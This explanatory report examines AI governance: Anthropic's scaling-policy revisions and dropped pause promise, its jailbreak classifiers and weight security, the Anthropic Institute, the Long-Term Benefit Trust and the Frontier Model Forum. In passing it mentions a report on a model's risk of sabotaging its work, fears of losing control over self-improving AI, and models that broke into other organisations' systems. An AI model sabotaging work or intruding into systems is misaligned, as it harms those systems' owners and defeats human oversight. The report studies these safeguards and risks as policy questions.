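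The promise to pause also helped Anthropic stand out. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, called it "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so "within a few months". Google DeepMind's framework came out eight months after Anthropic's, days before the Seoul summit, so the summit may have been part of the reason.

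### The safeguards on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025, with level 3 safeguards for the first time. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the main protection against misuse was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read what users type and what Claude writes, and block answers that could help someone make a biological weapon. Experts had told Anthropic that an attacker would need help with many difficult steps over a long time, so it concentrated on "universal jailbreaks", which reliably get past a model's defences, and worried less about single facts that anyone can look up. It also paid outsiders to report such jailbreaks, watched black markets for them, and let vetted organisations apply for exemptions.

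Anthropic added more than 100 security controls to protect the weights. Employees who needed access had to get a second person's approval each time, and the permission expired automatically. Anthropic also began limiting how fast data could leave its secure systems. A model's weights are a very large file, so a thief who can only copy them slowly is easier to catch.

Anthropic hasn't published the total cost of its level 3 safeguards. It said that the classifiers added "moderate" computing costs and would sometimes block legitimate questions. 5.2% of its employees worked on security and related jobs, just above the bottom of the 5–10% range its policy expected. Anthropic later described the cost of the safeguards as reasonable. A less careful company might also have been willing to pay for them, so they are a weaker costly signal than a pause would have been.

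The best evidence that the policy mattered is that Anthropic applied these protections to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them. The policy required Anthropic to treat a model as dangerous unless it could show that the model was safely below the threshold. After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet earlier that year, Anthropic decided to prepare the safeguards before the next model might need them. A company without such a rule could have waited for proof, which would have taken a long time. In February 2026, Anthropic still called its evidence on biological risk ambiguous, even after supporting a large laboratory trial.

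Anthropic says that some other companies have since introduced similar classifiers. OpenAI put comparable biological safeguards on its ChatGPT agent in July 2025, under its own Preparedness Framework. This was only two months after Anthropic introduced its classifiers, so OpenAI had probably started work before it saw them. The frameworks may have worked at both companies, or both companies may have been responding to the same danger and the same fear of being blamed for an attack, and would have built the classifiers without the frameworks.

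### Rules that changed before they applied

Anthropic revised the policy several times before it dropped the promise to pause. Some revisions added thresholds or detail, but others removed requirements that were about to matter.

| Date | What Anthropic loosened | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| October 15, 2024 | A model's ability to copy itself no longer triggered level 3 automatically | Seven months before the first level 3 release |
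| March 31, 2025 | Anthropic no longer had to define tests for the next level before reaching the current one | Seven weeks before that release |
| May 14, 2025 | Level 3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders | Eight days before that release |
| February 24, 2026 | A threshold for AI that could do a junior researcher's job disappeared | Two weeks after Anthropic said it was becoming hard to rule out |

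The May 2025 change looks the most suspicious. Anthropic's security standard stopped requiring protection against sophisticated insiders. Previously it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defines a sophisticated insider as anyone who has, or can request, access to systems that process model weights. These are the employees best placed to steal a model. Anthropic argued that would-be bioweapon makers were more likely to get help through a jailbreak than through stolen weights, and that few employees could carry out a theft. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic could have made it months earlier. The timing suggests that it was not sure it could meet the old standard when Claude Opus 4 was ready, though it has never said so. The rule that a second person must approve access still offers some protection against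 these insiders.

The March change did less harm than it may seem, because in the same update Anthropic added more advanced thresholds for weapons and for AI research, which partly defined what would come after level 3. But it still hadn't worked out most of the level 4 safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4.

In February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully replace an entry-level researcher, but that this judgement was "more subjective than we would like". If the model had crossed that threshold, Anthropic would have had to develop an argument that it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing its own goals to an acceptable level, though the policy did not say that it had to publish the argument. Anthropic removed the threshold two weeks later. It did publish a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its work, which probably contained much of what the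 argument would have. Outsiders therefore probably lost little information, but Anthropic no longer had to argue that the risk was acceptable.

### The policy before and after February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, differs from the last one before the rewrite in these ways:

| Situation | May 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards aren't ready | Use equally good temporary measures, or else withdraw the model or delete its weights. Pause training of equally capable models until security is ready | No general duty to stop, though Anthropic "would strongly consider" it |
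| A competitor goes ahead without safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own, but must admit the risk and press for regulation | The duties to delay mostly don't apply |
| AI dramatically speeds up AI research | Security must stop states from stealing the weights | Such security is a recommendation for the whole industry |
| Reporting | Summaries of test results and safeguards with new models | A risk report every three to six months, covering some unreleased models too |
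| Outside review | A yearly check that Anthropic followed its procedures | The same check, plus reviews of some risk reports |

Anthropic had already weakened the promise in October 2024 by adding a clause that allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. This reversed its 2023 position. Anthropic still opened its 2025 policy by describing it as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The exception was in footnote 17, attached to a sentence about who approves changes. Williams and Freund think Anthropic gave people the impression that the promise was binding and failed to correct that impression.

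Anthropic left its existing level 3 protections in place in February 2026 and promised to maintain or improve them whatever its competitors do. In April it clarified that it was still free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Any company has that freedom, though, and Anthropic's earlier promise to pause was valuable because it might have made the company pause against its wishes.

### Would pausing alone make the world safer?

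Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade other companies or governments to act. Governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth. One company alone might be unable to build some of the safeguards that more capable models would need. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

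Its main argument is that a careful developer that stops alone may leave the frontier to careless ones. It would then lose the ability to do useful safety research and to influence others. On this view, pausing alone reduces the total risk only if

A + B > C

where A is the risk from the company's own models that a pause avoids, B is the reduction in risk if other companies or governments follow its example, and C is the risk added by its loss of influence.

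Anthropic thinks C could be larger than A and B together. Williams and Freund agree that the problem is real, but point out that a pause would be a credible warning and could push others to act, which would make B larger. Nobody has measured A, B or C. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it based its decision to give up the promise on a forecast. The forecast also suits Anthropic commercially, and any leading developer could make the same argument. If all of them do, none will stop, even if they would all prefer a slower race.

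Anthropic's example of an impossible safeguard is also weaker than it looks, because it doesn't show that Anthropic couldn't have met the next security standard in its old policy. The example comes from a report by RAND, an American research organisation, which says that the highest of its five security levels is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies. Williams and Freund equate Anthropic's next standard with RAND's fourth level. The example is still relevant, because Anthropic had said it might need security above that level for AI that dramatically speeds up research.

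A better argument for the change is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model was dangerous. Anthropic itself judged whether it had crossed a threshold, and crossing one could require it to add expensive safeguards or halt. In November 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. This fits the argument, because meeting the threshold no longer required a halt. Under the 2025 policy, a similar finding would have required Anthropic to protect its weights from theft by states. The new policy may therefore have made Anthropic more honest about the danger while requiring it to do less in response.

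Critics disagree about how much credit Anthropic deserves for its openness. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments" in favour of arguments it found reasonable. But he preferred that it drop the commitments openly rather than break them silently later. Williams and Freund were rather negative at first but became more positive after studying what replaced the promise, which they think makes the company more transparent. They had already thought a pause unlikely, so the promise's removal worried them less than it worried others. They still argue that a company that blames a lack of regulation should push harder for it, and that Anthropic could have made more promises that don't depend on competitors, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

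### Risk reports, a roadmap and outside reviewers

Anthropic now publishes risk reports in place of the promise to pause. Each report must explain the dangers of Anthropic's models, the safeguards, and why the company thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. The reports also cover some models that only employees use. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by citing risks that other companies create anyway, it needs approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body it set up to help oversee the company.

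Anthropic must get an outside review of a report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions. Anthropic's executives, the board or the Trust can decide that the second condition is met. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to demand a review in other cases and to approve the choice of reviewer. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. They see almost everything and can publish their disagreements, but they can't stop a release.

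Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it describes as ambitious but not binding. By April 2026 it had met two of them by launching research projects on unusually strong security and writing an internal report on how changing the way it keeps data could improve its safeguards. These goals were easy to check, but a company can launch a project without making anything more secure. Anthropic then replaced the goal of launching the projects with more detailed goals for the projects themselves.

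Two conditional promises to delay also remain. If Anthropic develops a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable one, it will hold the model back until it can make a strong case for its safety. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model is containing the risk well, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good. Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, the situation that worries Anthropic most. Then, it promises only to make a significant effort to match any better safeguard that a competitor has introduced at a similar or lower cost.

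### What other developers allow themselves

OpenAI had already made its safeguards depend on its competitors, through a clause in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which it still hadn't updated by September 2026. When it announced that version, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also check that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and quoted Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute.

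OpenAI's clause is narrower than Anthropic's in that it applies only after a competitor has released a dangerous system, while Anthropic's current duties to delay can lapse as soon as a competitor is close behind. OpenAI also kept its rule about slowing down for "critical" dangers, and followed that rule with Astra in August 2026.

Google DeepMind wrote a broader condition into the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, saying that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted them too. It has revised the framework twice since, most recently in *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judges the latest revision an improvement, with a higher security standard among its changes. But it finds that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with little accountability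 to outsiders.

These clauses make sense for each company, but together they let one careless developer lower everyone's standards. They also make the companies' frameworks less useful to the public during a race, when the pressure to cut corners is strongest.

### What is a promise worth if its author can rewrite it?

Some critics conclude that such a promise has no force at all. That goes too far, because rewriting it has a cost. A company will keep the promise as long as

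cost of keeping it < cost of rewriting it

Suppose, with invented numbers, that publicly breaking a safety promise would cost Anthropic $1bn in lost customers and recruits. It would then keep a promise to build safeguards costing $100m, but not a promise to pause for six months at a cost of $20bn. Such promises can make a company spend moderate sums on safety, but they will probably fail when safety becomes very expensive.

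Anthropic's record fits this pattern fairly well. It built the level 3 safeguards, which it had the resources to do, and withdrew its promise to pause before it had to pause and find out how much it would lose. The small changes fit too, such as the change to the footnote about insiders, which did Anthropic very little harm because few people read it.

Anthropic lost some trust by removing its promise to pause in February 2026. Critics cited the removal in the "MisAnthropic" statement in November, according to Mint, but investors still bought about $81bn of the company's shares that week. The promise doesn't seem to have mattered much to investors. It may have mattered more to employees, but there is no good measure of that.

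The consequences for a company of rewriting a promise also depend on how visible the change is. Anthropic keeps its old policies online with a list of changes, which makes it easy for critics to compare them. In April 2026, Google DeepMind published a revision without a press release for the first time. Each company that weakens a promise makes it easier for the next to do the same. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will copy Anthropic in dropping commitments but not in publishing risk reports.

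#### Laws that require a framework

California, New York and the European Union have adopted rules that push large developers to publish safety frameworks. California's law, in force since January 2026, also requires them to follow what they publish and to explain any material change within 30 days. The state can seek up to $1m for each violation. The law makes it riskier to break a promise secretly, but a company can still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and gives a reason.

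The voluntary promises may also fall outside these laws. Anthropic handles its legal duties in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, and OpenAI has a separate Frontier Governance Framework. A developer can then keep ambitious promises in one document and put only what the law requires in the other. As a result, a regulator may have no power to enforce the promises that most improve a company's reputation. The separation may still be sensible, since a company that faces fines for missing an ambitious goal will probably set a modest one.

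Anthropic's policy has few protections against sudden changes. The board must consult the Trust before approving a change, but the Trust has no veto under the policy. In 2025, Anthropic promised to publish each new version before it took effect, but it can now publish on the same day. OpenAI, by contrast, must warn California's attorney general before weakening its safety committee. Withdrawing the promise to pause would have been harder if Anthropic had needed the Trust's consent or had to give six months' notice, and the notice period would have given employees and customers time to object.

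## The Anthropic Institute: a research institute inside a developer

Anthropic launched a research institute on March 11, 2026, 15 days after it withdrew its promise to pause. The Anthropic Institute uses internal company data to study how powerful AI affects jobs, security and society. Its staff have published findings that outsiders could not have made, some of them uncomfortable for an AI company. But no public record shows that their research has changed a model release, a price, a policy or a safeguard. Anthropic also has a safety body with formal power, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which does no research but elects most of the company's board.

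### The launch

Anthropic said the Institute would report "candidly" to the public on what the company was learning as it built frontier models. Its staff would also talk to workers and industries that AI might displace, and what they heard would inform how the company acts. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's seven co-founders, became head of the Institute, with the new title of Head of Public Benefit.

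The Institute began with about 30 people from three existing teams, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*. The Frontier Red Team tests how dangerous models can be, Societal Impacts studies how people use them, and Economic Research tracks their effect on jobs. Anthropic also named three new hires. Matt Botvinick, formerly of Google DeepMind, would lead work on AI and the rule of law. Anton Korinek, an economist on leave from the University of Virginia, would study how AI could change the economy. Zoë Hitzig, who had worked on AI's social effects at OpenAI, would connect the economic research to model training.

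In the same announcement, Anthropic said it was enlarging its public policy team and opening its first Washington office. Sarah Heck runs that team, so research and lobbying have separate heads, but their work overlaps. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a set of proposals to governments, Anthropic says it will use the Institute to keep developing its views on how to tax and share AI's gains.

Anthropic was also suing 17 federal agencies and the Executive Office of the President over its classification as a supply-chain risk. A public-spirited institute could help a company in such a dispute, but the three teams were doing this research before the launch, so the lawsuit can explain at most the institute's timing and name.

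### New or renamed?

Ekpotu (2026), in *Anthropic Launches Institute to Examine AI's Impact on Jobs, Security, and Society*, called the Institute "a new research arm". A company can create a nominally new safety body by regrouping people it already employs. To check for this, a reader can list the staff, money, publications and powers that the body's parts had before the launch, and credit the launch only with what the new body has beyond that.

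| | Before the launch | After the launch | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Three teams, about 30 people | The same teams and at least three prominent hires | About a tenth more at first |
| Budget | Not public | Not public | Unknown |
| Publications | The Economic Index, studies of AI agents and of work at Anthropic | These lines of research, and reports on self-improving AI and the future economy | At least two large reports |
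| Powers | None announced | None announced | None known |

At first the Institute was mostly a new name for existing teams. In its announcement, Anthropic linked only to research the teams had already finished. A week later it published a survey of nearly 81,000 Claude users, which it must have started well before the launch. In December, Anthropic's *Research* page still listed the three teams separately, with 97 posts between them. That total covers all years, so it doesn't show whether they published faster after joining.

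Korinek's work is the clearest addition, because he joined at the launch and his team published a large study six months later. But Anthropic hired him into its existing economics team, which it could have done without an institute. The name may have helped to attract him, but outsiders can't know that. The Institute is also small. Anthropic had about 5,300 staff at the end of September, according to thezvi. Thirty people would be 0.6% of that, though the Institute has probably grown too.

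### What it has published

Anthropic (2026) published a research agenda on May 7 with four parts: the spread of AI through the economy, new threats and how to withstand them, the behaviour of AI systems in everyday use, and AI that does AI research. The answers to some of its questions could cost Anthropic money. One question is whether AI companies could work with governments to slow the spread of AI in a particular industry, much as central banks adjust interest rates. Another is who should have the power to slow AI research if it begins to accelerate out of control. But the agenda has no deadlines, and Anthropic calls it a "living" document, so the Institute can drop a question without breaking a promise.

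#### Self-improving AI

The Institute promised details of how AI was speeding up work at Anthropic, and it delivered them within a month. In *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Clark reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. They added that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity, because it measures lines of code and not their quality.

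The Institute's researchers also tested research judgement, which people still supply. They found 129 moments at which a colleague working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed various Claude models the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's idea or the human's was better. The best model beat the human 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The researchers had picked moments when the human did badly, which made it easy for the models to do better. At 127 moments when the human had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. Favaro and Clark reported this second result, which a company that only wanted to impress people could have left out, but they put it in a footnote.

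Favaro and Clark warned that if AI systems begin to build their own successors, people might lose control of them. They wanted the world to have the option of pausing AI development, and expected Anthropic to take part if other leading developers verifiably stopped too. The Institute would research how to verify that developers had stopped. Fortune (2026) described their report as urging an industrywide pause, which is more than they asked for.

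The report came out days after Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares, and Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) cited an old complaint that the company practises "doom marketing". Mark Riedl, a Georgia Institute of Technology professor quoted in Scientific American, accused the big AI companies of jumping on a "hype train". Favaro and Clark's factual claims have held up fairly well. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that METR, an outside group, studied internal data and concluded in November that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. That is much less than eightfold, but it is a real acceleration.

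#### Jobs and pay

The September study by Korinek and colleagues modelled the US economy as a collection of tasks that AI can speed up, take over or leave alone. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* gives the results for 2030 in three scenarios. Workers' total income is their share of the economy multiplied by its size, which in the extreme scenario is

0.452 × $44.4 trillion = $20.1 trillion

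The following table shows the same calculation for the other cases. The first row is calculated backwards from the growth figures, using today's 60% share for workers.

| Scenario | GDP in 2030 | Workers' share | Workers' income | Income of capital owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $33.5tn | 60% | $20.1tn | $13.4tn |
| Modest | $34.1tn | 59.4% | $20.3tn | $13.8tn |
| Substantial | $36.3tn | 56.1% | $20.4tn | $15.9tn |
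| Extreme | $44.4tn | 45.2% | $20.1tn | $24.3tn |

In the extreme scenario, AI adds about $10.9 trillion a year to the economy, and almost all of it goes to the owners of capital. Pay for knowledge workers falls by more than 10%. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) adds that white-collar employment falls by more than 20% and overall unemployment reaches nearly 12%.

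Eighteen economists, including Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, commented on a draft, and Anthropic published the objections it had not yet dealt with. This is more scrutiny than companies usually invite for their own research. Some reviewers thought the extreme case was more a thought experiment than a scenario. Others doubted that the jobs most exposed to AI would shrink at all. The model also leaves out any response by governments.

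In October the economics team reported on Anthropic itself. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that junior positions made up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring than before. Over the same period AI agents took on far more work, and by August they worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. The timing doesn't prove that one trend caused the other.

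#### How unwelcome are these findings?

A forecast of falling pay is bad publicity for a company that sells AI to employers, and it gives politicians a reason to tax or restrict the product. But investors can infer from the same forecast that AI could be worth trillions of dollars a year to its owners. Wilmers and colleagues also found that Anthropic's staff produced more code and closed more sales per person, which is what business customers hope for. These publications are good evidence that the Institute's staff can discuss harm openly, but weaker evidence of independence, because each also makes Claude look powerful.

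A better test would be a finding that Claude harms its users or doesn't work. Anthropic came closest to that on December 2, with a study of wellbeing, a subject the Societal Impacts team covers. It surveyed 2,192 Claude users, and 624 of them answered again six months later. Their confidence in their own abilities fell from 4.21 to 4.12 on a five-point scale, and by 0.27 points among those aged 18 to 24. The researchers found no evidence that changes in people's use of Claude explained the fall. Exame's *Usar o Claude faz diferença no bem-estar?* (2026) points out that the study had no comparison group of people who didn't use Claude, so it couldn't show whether Claude caused the fall.

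### Has any decision changed?

Anthropic wrote in May that the Institute "will shape the decisions Anthropic makes", and gave two examples. The first was the Economic Index, which is older than the Institute and regularly releases data on how people use Claude. The second was Project Glasswing, which gave selected partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in important software. Anthropic said that analyses of cyber threats inform projects like this one.

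Glasswing is the decision the Institute is most likely to have influenced. But the Institute was 27 days old when Anthropic announced in April that it would not release the model publicly. The Frontier Red Team had been testing models for dangerous abilities long before the merger and would presumably have tested this one without it. If the team's analysis did change the plan, the merger should not get the credit.

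Anthropic claims more broadly on its *Societal Impacts* page that it turns the team's findings into changes to Claude's behaviour and products, but it does not link any particular change to a particular finding. The Institute may well influence decisions in private conversations. However, there is sworn testimony about two delays for OpenAI's safety committee, and there is no comparable public evidence for the Institute.

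Anthropic's plans for self-improving AI have hardly reflected the Institute's worries about it. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2026), argued that a company that wants a slowdown and has the best model should stop its own staff from using that model for AI research, though he does not want a slowdown himself. Favaro and Clark's report repeats Anthropic's case against pausing alone. thezvi reads the share filing as showing that recursive self-improvement is Anthropic's core business plan and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it.

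### Who can overrule it or close it?

Anthropic's announcement of the Institute included no budget, no rule about who approves publications and no protection against closure. Unless unpublished rules prevent it, the company's executives can cut the Institute's funding or dissolve it, as OpenAI's executives did with the Superalignment team.

Clark's standing gives the institute some informal protection. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the founders control 50.1% of the voting power on general shareholder matters through a company in which he has one of seven votes. Executives would find him much harder to ignore than OpenAI's executives found Leike. But this protection would last only as long as he stayed active at the company. OpenAI's Superalignment team also had a co-founder to speak for it, Sutskever, until he stopped coming to work. Clark also holds about 242 million Anthropic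 shares, so he would lose a great deal from research that damaged the company.

Nobody has said publicly who can stop the Institute from publishing something. The METR assessment in November suggests where the limits are. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, acknowledged that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" from it, because the details were commercially sensitive and could speed up others' work. The Institute's employees work on the same subject, and they probably cannot publish what the company removed from an outsider's report.

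### Inside or outside?

The argument for putting such an institute inside a developer is that its researchers can use the company's internal data. No outsider could have measured how much of Anthropic's code Claude writes, or compared the hours worked by the company's agents and its staff. Researchers inside the company can also see a change months before it appears in public statistics.

Anthropic tested how far outsiders could do the same work. In a pilot in spring 2026, groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR each designed their own studies of about 250,000 Claude conversations. According to Anthropic (2026), a researcher writes a question, Claude answers it for every conversation, and the researcher sees only the totals. The outsiders couldn't refine their questions over several weeks, as Anthropic's staff do, because each dataset had to pass a privacy review before they saw it. They practised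 on a public collection of chats instead, but some questions that had worked there produced misleading categories when applied to the Claude conversations. Anthropic found the pilot slow and expensive.

Inside researchers have an advantage, but the pilot weakens the argument that only they can do the work, because the outside groups also produced findings. The Stanford team, for example, found that more than half of the conversations involved people handing over consequential tasks, contrary to earlier research.

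The argument against an institute inside a developer is that it studies the company that funds it. Anthropic concedes that developers often publish analyses that address their own questions rather than those of outside researchers. The Health Effects Institute could rely on government money if carmakers disliked a result, but the Anthropic Institute has no known second funder.

Anthropic could easily fix some of this. In the pilot, its contracts with outside researchers limited its review to privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, and left the researchers free to publish inconvenient findings. "Confidential information" is a broad exception, but the researchers at least have a written right to publish. Anthropic could give its own institute the same right, along with a budget fixed for several years, and make both public.

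### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, like OpenAI's business, but it noted that this legal form makes directors answerable only to stockholders. In 2023 its founders therefore set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust and gave its trustees a special class of stock, Class T. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains that this stock carries the right to elect directors, and that the number would rise over time. The Trust elected one of five directors in late 2023 and can now elect a majority.

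#### The trustees

Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. Trustees own no Anthropic stock, and the company pays them only for their time. The Trust is meant to have five trustees. It had four by July 2026, and Anthropic planned to add a fifth, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The chair, Neil Buddy Shah, comes from global health, and Richard Fontaine comes from national security. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge on California's supreme court, joined in January, and Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, joined in July.

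Anthropic's original description of the Trust listed AI safety first among the trustees' fields of expertise, but when it announced Bernanke's appointment, it listed the four trustees' experience as global health, national security, law, policy and economics. Paul Christiano, the safety researcher who now sits on OpenAI's safety committee, was an early trustee but has left. thezvi thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees with these backgrounds may be good at judging people and institutions, but they will need someone else to tell them whether a model is dangerous.

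#### What the Trust can do

The Trust elects and removes board directors, and it advises the board and management. It can't dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, but it could replace directors with people who would. Doing so would be slow and drastic, which makes it badly suited to stopping a single risky release.

Others can also override the Trust. Under the 2023 design, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change it without the trustees' consent, and critics complained that Anthropic had not disclosed the exact conditions. By thezvi's reading of the 2026 share filing, the founders can overrule the Trust if employees vote with them. Employees vote through another special class of stock, which Anthropic allots mostly according to how many shares each employee has pledged to charity. The trustees are therefore well protected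 against outside investors, but less so against founders and employees voting together.

Because the Trust elects most of the board, Anthropic is also exempt from one ordinary check. It counts as a "controlled company" under the Nasdaq stock exchange's rules, so it doesn't need an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. But the board now has a safety and risk committee, whose two members are Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

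#### Has it used its power?

Anthropic (2026) credits the Trust with choosing two directors, the technology executive Jay Kreps and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. Hastings joined in May 2025, and Shah cited his leadership, his philanthropy and his interest in AI's effects on society (Advanced Television's *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025)). An ordinary board might also have picked either man, so the appointments don't show that the Trust made a difference. There is no public record of the Trust removing a director or forcing management to change a decision.

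The trustees write the closing commentary in Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). The company plans to publish such a report every year, which would give the trustees a regular chance to disagree in public.

Anthropic expects the Institute's research to become an important source of information for the Trust, and the Institute and the Trust worked on the research agenda together. This could give the research some influence, because the trustees can act on warnings that the Institute's staff can only publish. But it would also leave the trustees relying on employees of the company they are supposed to check. Bernanke, a trustee, will also advise Anthropic on its economic research, so he may have to judge the company based on work he helped guide.

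## Joint industry bodies: the Frontier Model Forum and the planned standards authority

The Anthropic Institute and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can influence only one company, and Anthropic gave competition as one reason for withdrawing its promise to pause. A joint industry body could in principle hold competitors to the same rules. The Frontier Model Forum, which six large companies run, has not done so. It helps its members share information about threats, but no member is publicly known to have held back a model because of it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning a stronger body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). They based the plan on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers, but according to current reports SAFA would lack most of what gives FINRA power over its members.

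### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Forum on July 26, 2023, five days after they made their commitments to the White House. In their joint announcement (Google, *Frontier Model Forum*), they promised to advance safety research and build a public library of solutions to support industry standards. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Elon Musk's xAI was still not a member in April 2026, according to Thomas's *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (2026).

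The members control the Forum. Their fees pay for it, and each voting member appoints one director, according to a tax filing published by Siviq. The directors listed in the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) mostly work on policy. They include Anthropic's head of global affairs and OpenAI's head of national security policy, who probably can't stop a training run themselves. The Forum is also small. Siviq reports revenue of about $2.0 million and spending of about $1.0 million in an early year.

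To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks and publish guidelines for dealing with them. According to the Forum's *Membership* page, it must also have a safety review that could delay a release, and help fund the Forum for at least three years. These conditions might make a company more careful before it joins. But Amazon and Meta joined in the same month that they promised, at the Seoul summit, to publish safety frameworks, so outsiders can't tell which commitment affected what they did.

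The Forum's publications are mostly short guides, including one from February 2025 on setting thresholds in safety frameworks and one from March 2025 on reporting tests for biological risks. It also gives grants to outside researchers through the AI Safety Fund. The four founding companies and several donors, among them Jaan Tallinn and the Packard Foundation, launched the fund in October 2023 with just over $10 million (Meridian Institute's *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023)). For comparison, Anthropic has committed to spending an average of at least $11 billion a year under its agreement with Amazon, or about $10 million every eight hours.

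Small grants can still pay for good research, but this fund has become less independent. The Meridian Institute, a separate nonprofit, managed the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The Forum now runs the fund itself, according to its *AI Safety Fund* page. This means an organisation that the developers control gives money to researchers who may need to criticise them. The fund has made two rounds of grants, and the Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow, urgent projects.

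#### Sharing information

All six members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about flaws in models, such as jailbreaks; threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models; and dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons. Sharing is voluntary. It could be useful because a jailbreak that works on one company's model may also work on another's.

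In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this had supported their efforts to make models safer. It gave no figures and named no safeguards that members had added. Because the sharing agreement isn't public, a commenter in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* couldn't tell whether or how anyone would enforce it, but thought private channels might let companies share research they would never publish.

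The channel also serves its members' commercial interests. *Frontier Model Forum*, a blog post that cites Bloomberg, says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using it in April 2026 to detect Chinese attempts to copy their models' abilities. Stopping these attempts may improve safety, since a copy may lack the original's safeguards, but it also protects the companies' revenue.

The Forum's published membership rules contain no penalties or grounds for expulsion. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed in 2026 that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, and there is no public sign that the Forum disciplined any of them. The members appoint the directors who would make any such decision.

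The Forum may still help its members' reputation in Washington. It says it does not lobby, but its executive director told a congressional subcommittee in June that the information-sharing arrangement was one of the Forum's achievements (Meserole, 2026).

### How the plan for SAFA came about

The three companies first wanted a government-backed body. On July 14, 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed a US-led standards body, funded by the industry and supervised by a federal agency. Its reviews of models before release would be voluntary at first but could later become a condition for selling them, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted stricter oversight by a federal agency that could block releases from its first day.

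Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The proposal would have put the new body under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises FINRA (Fortune, 2026).

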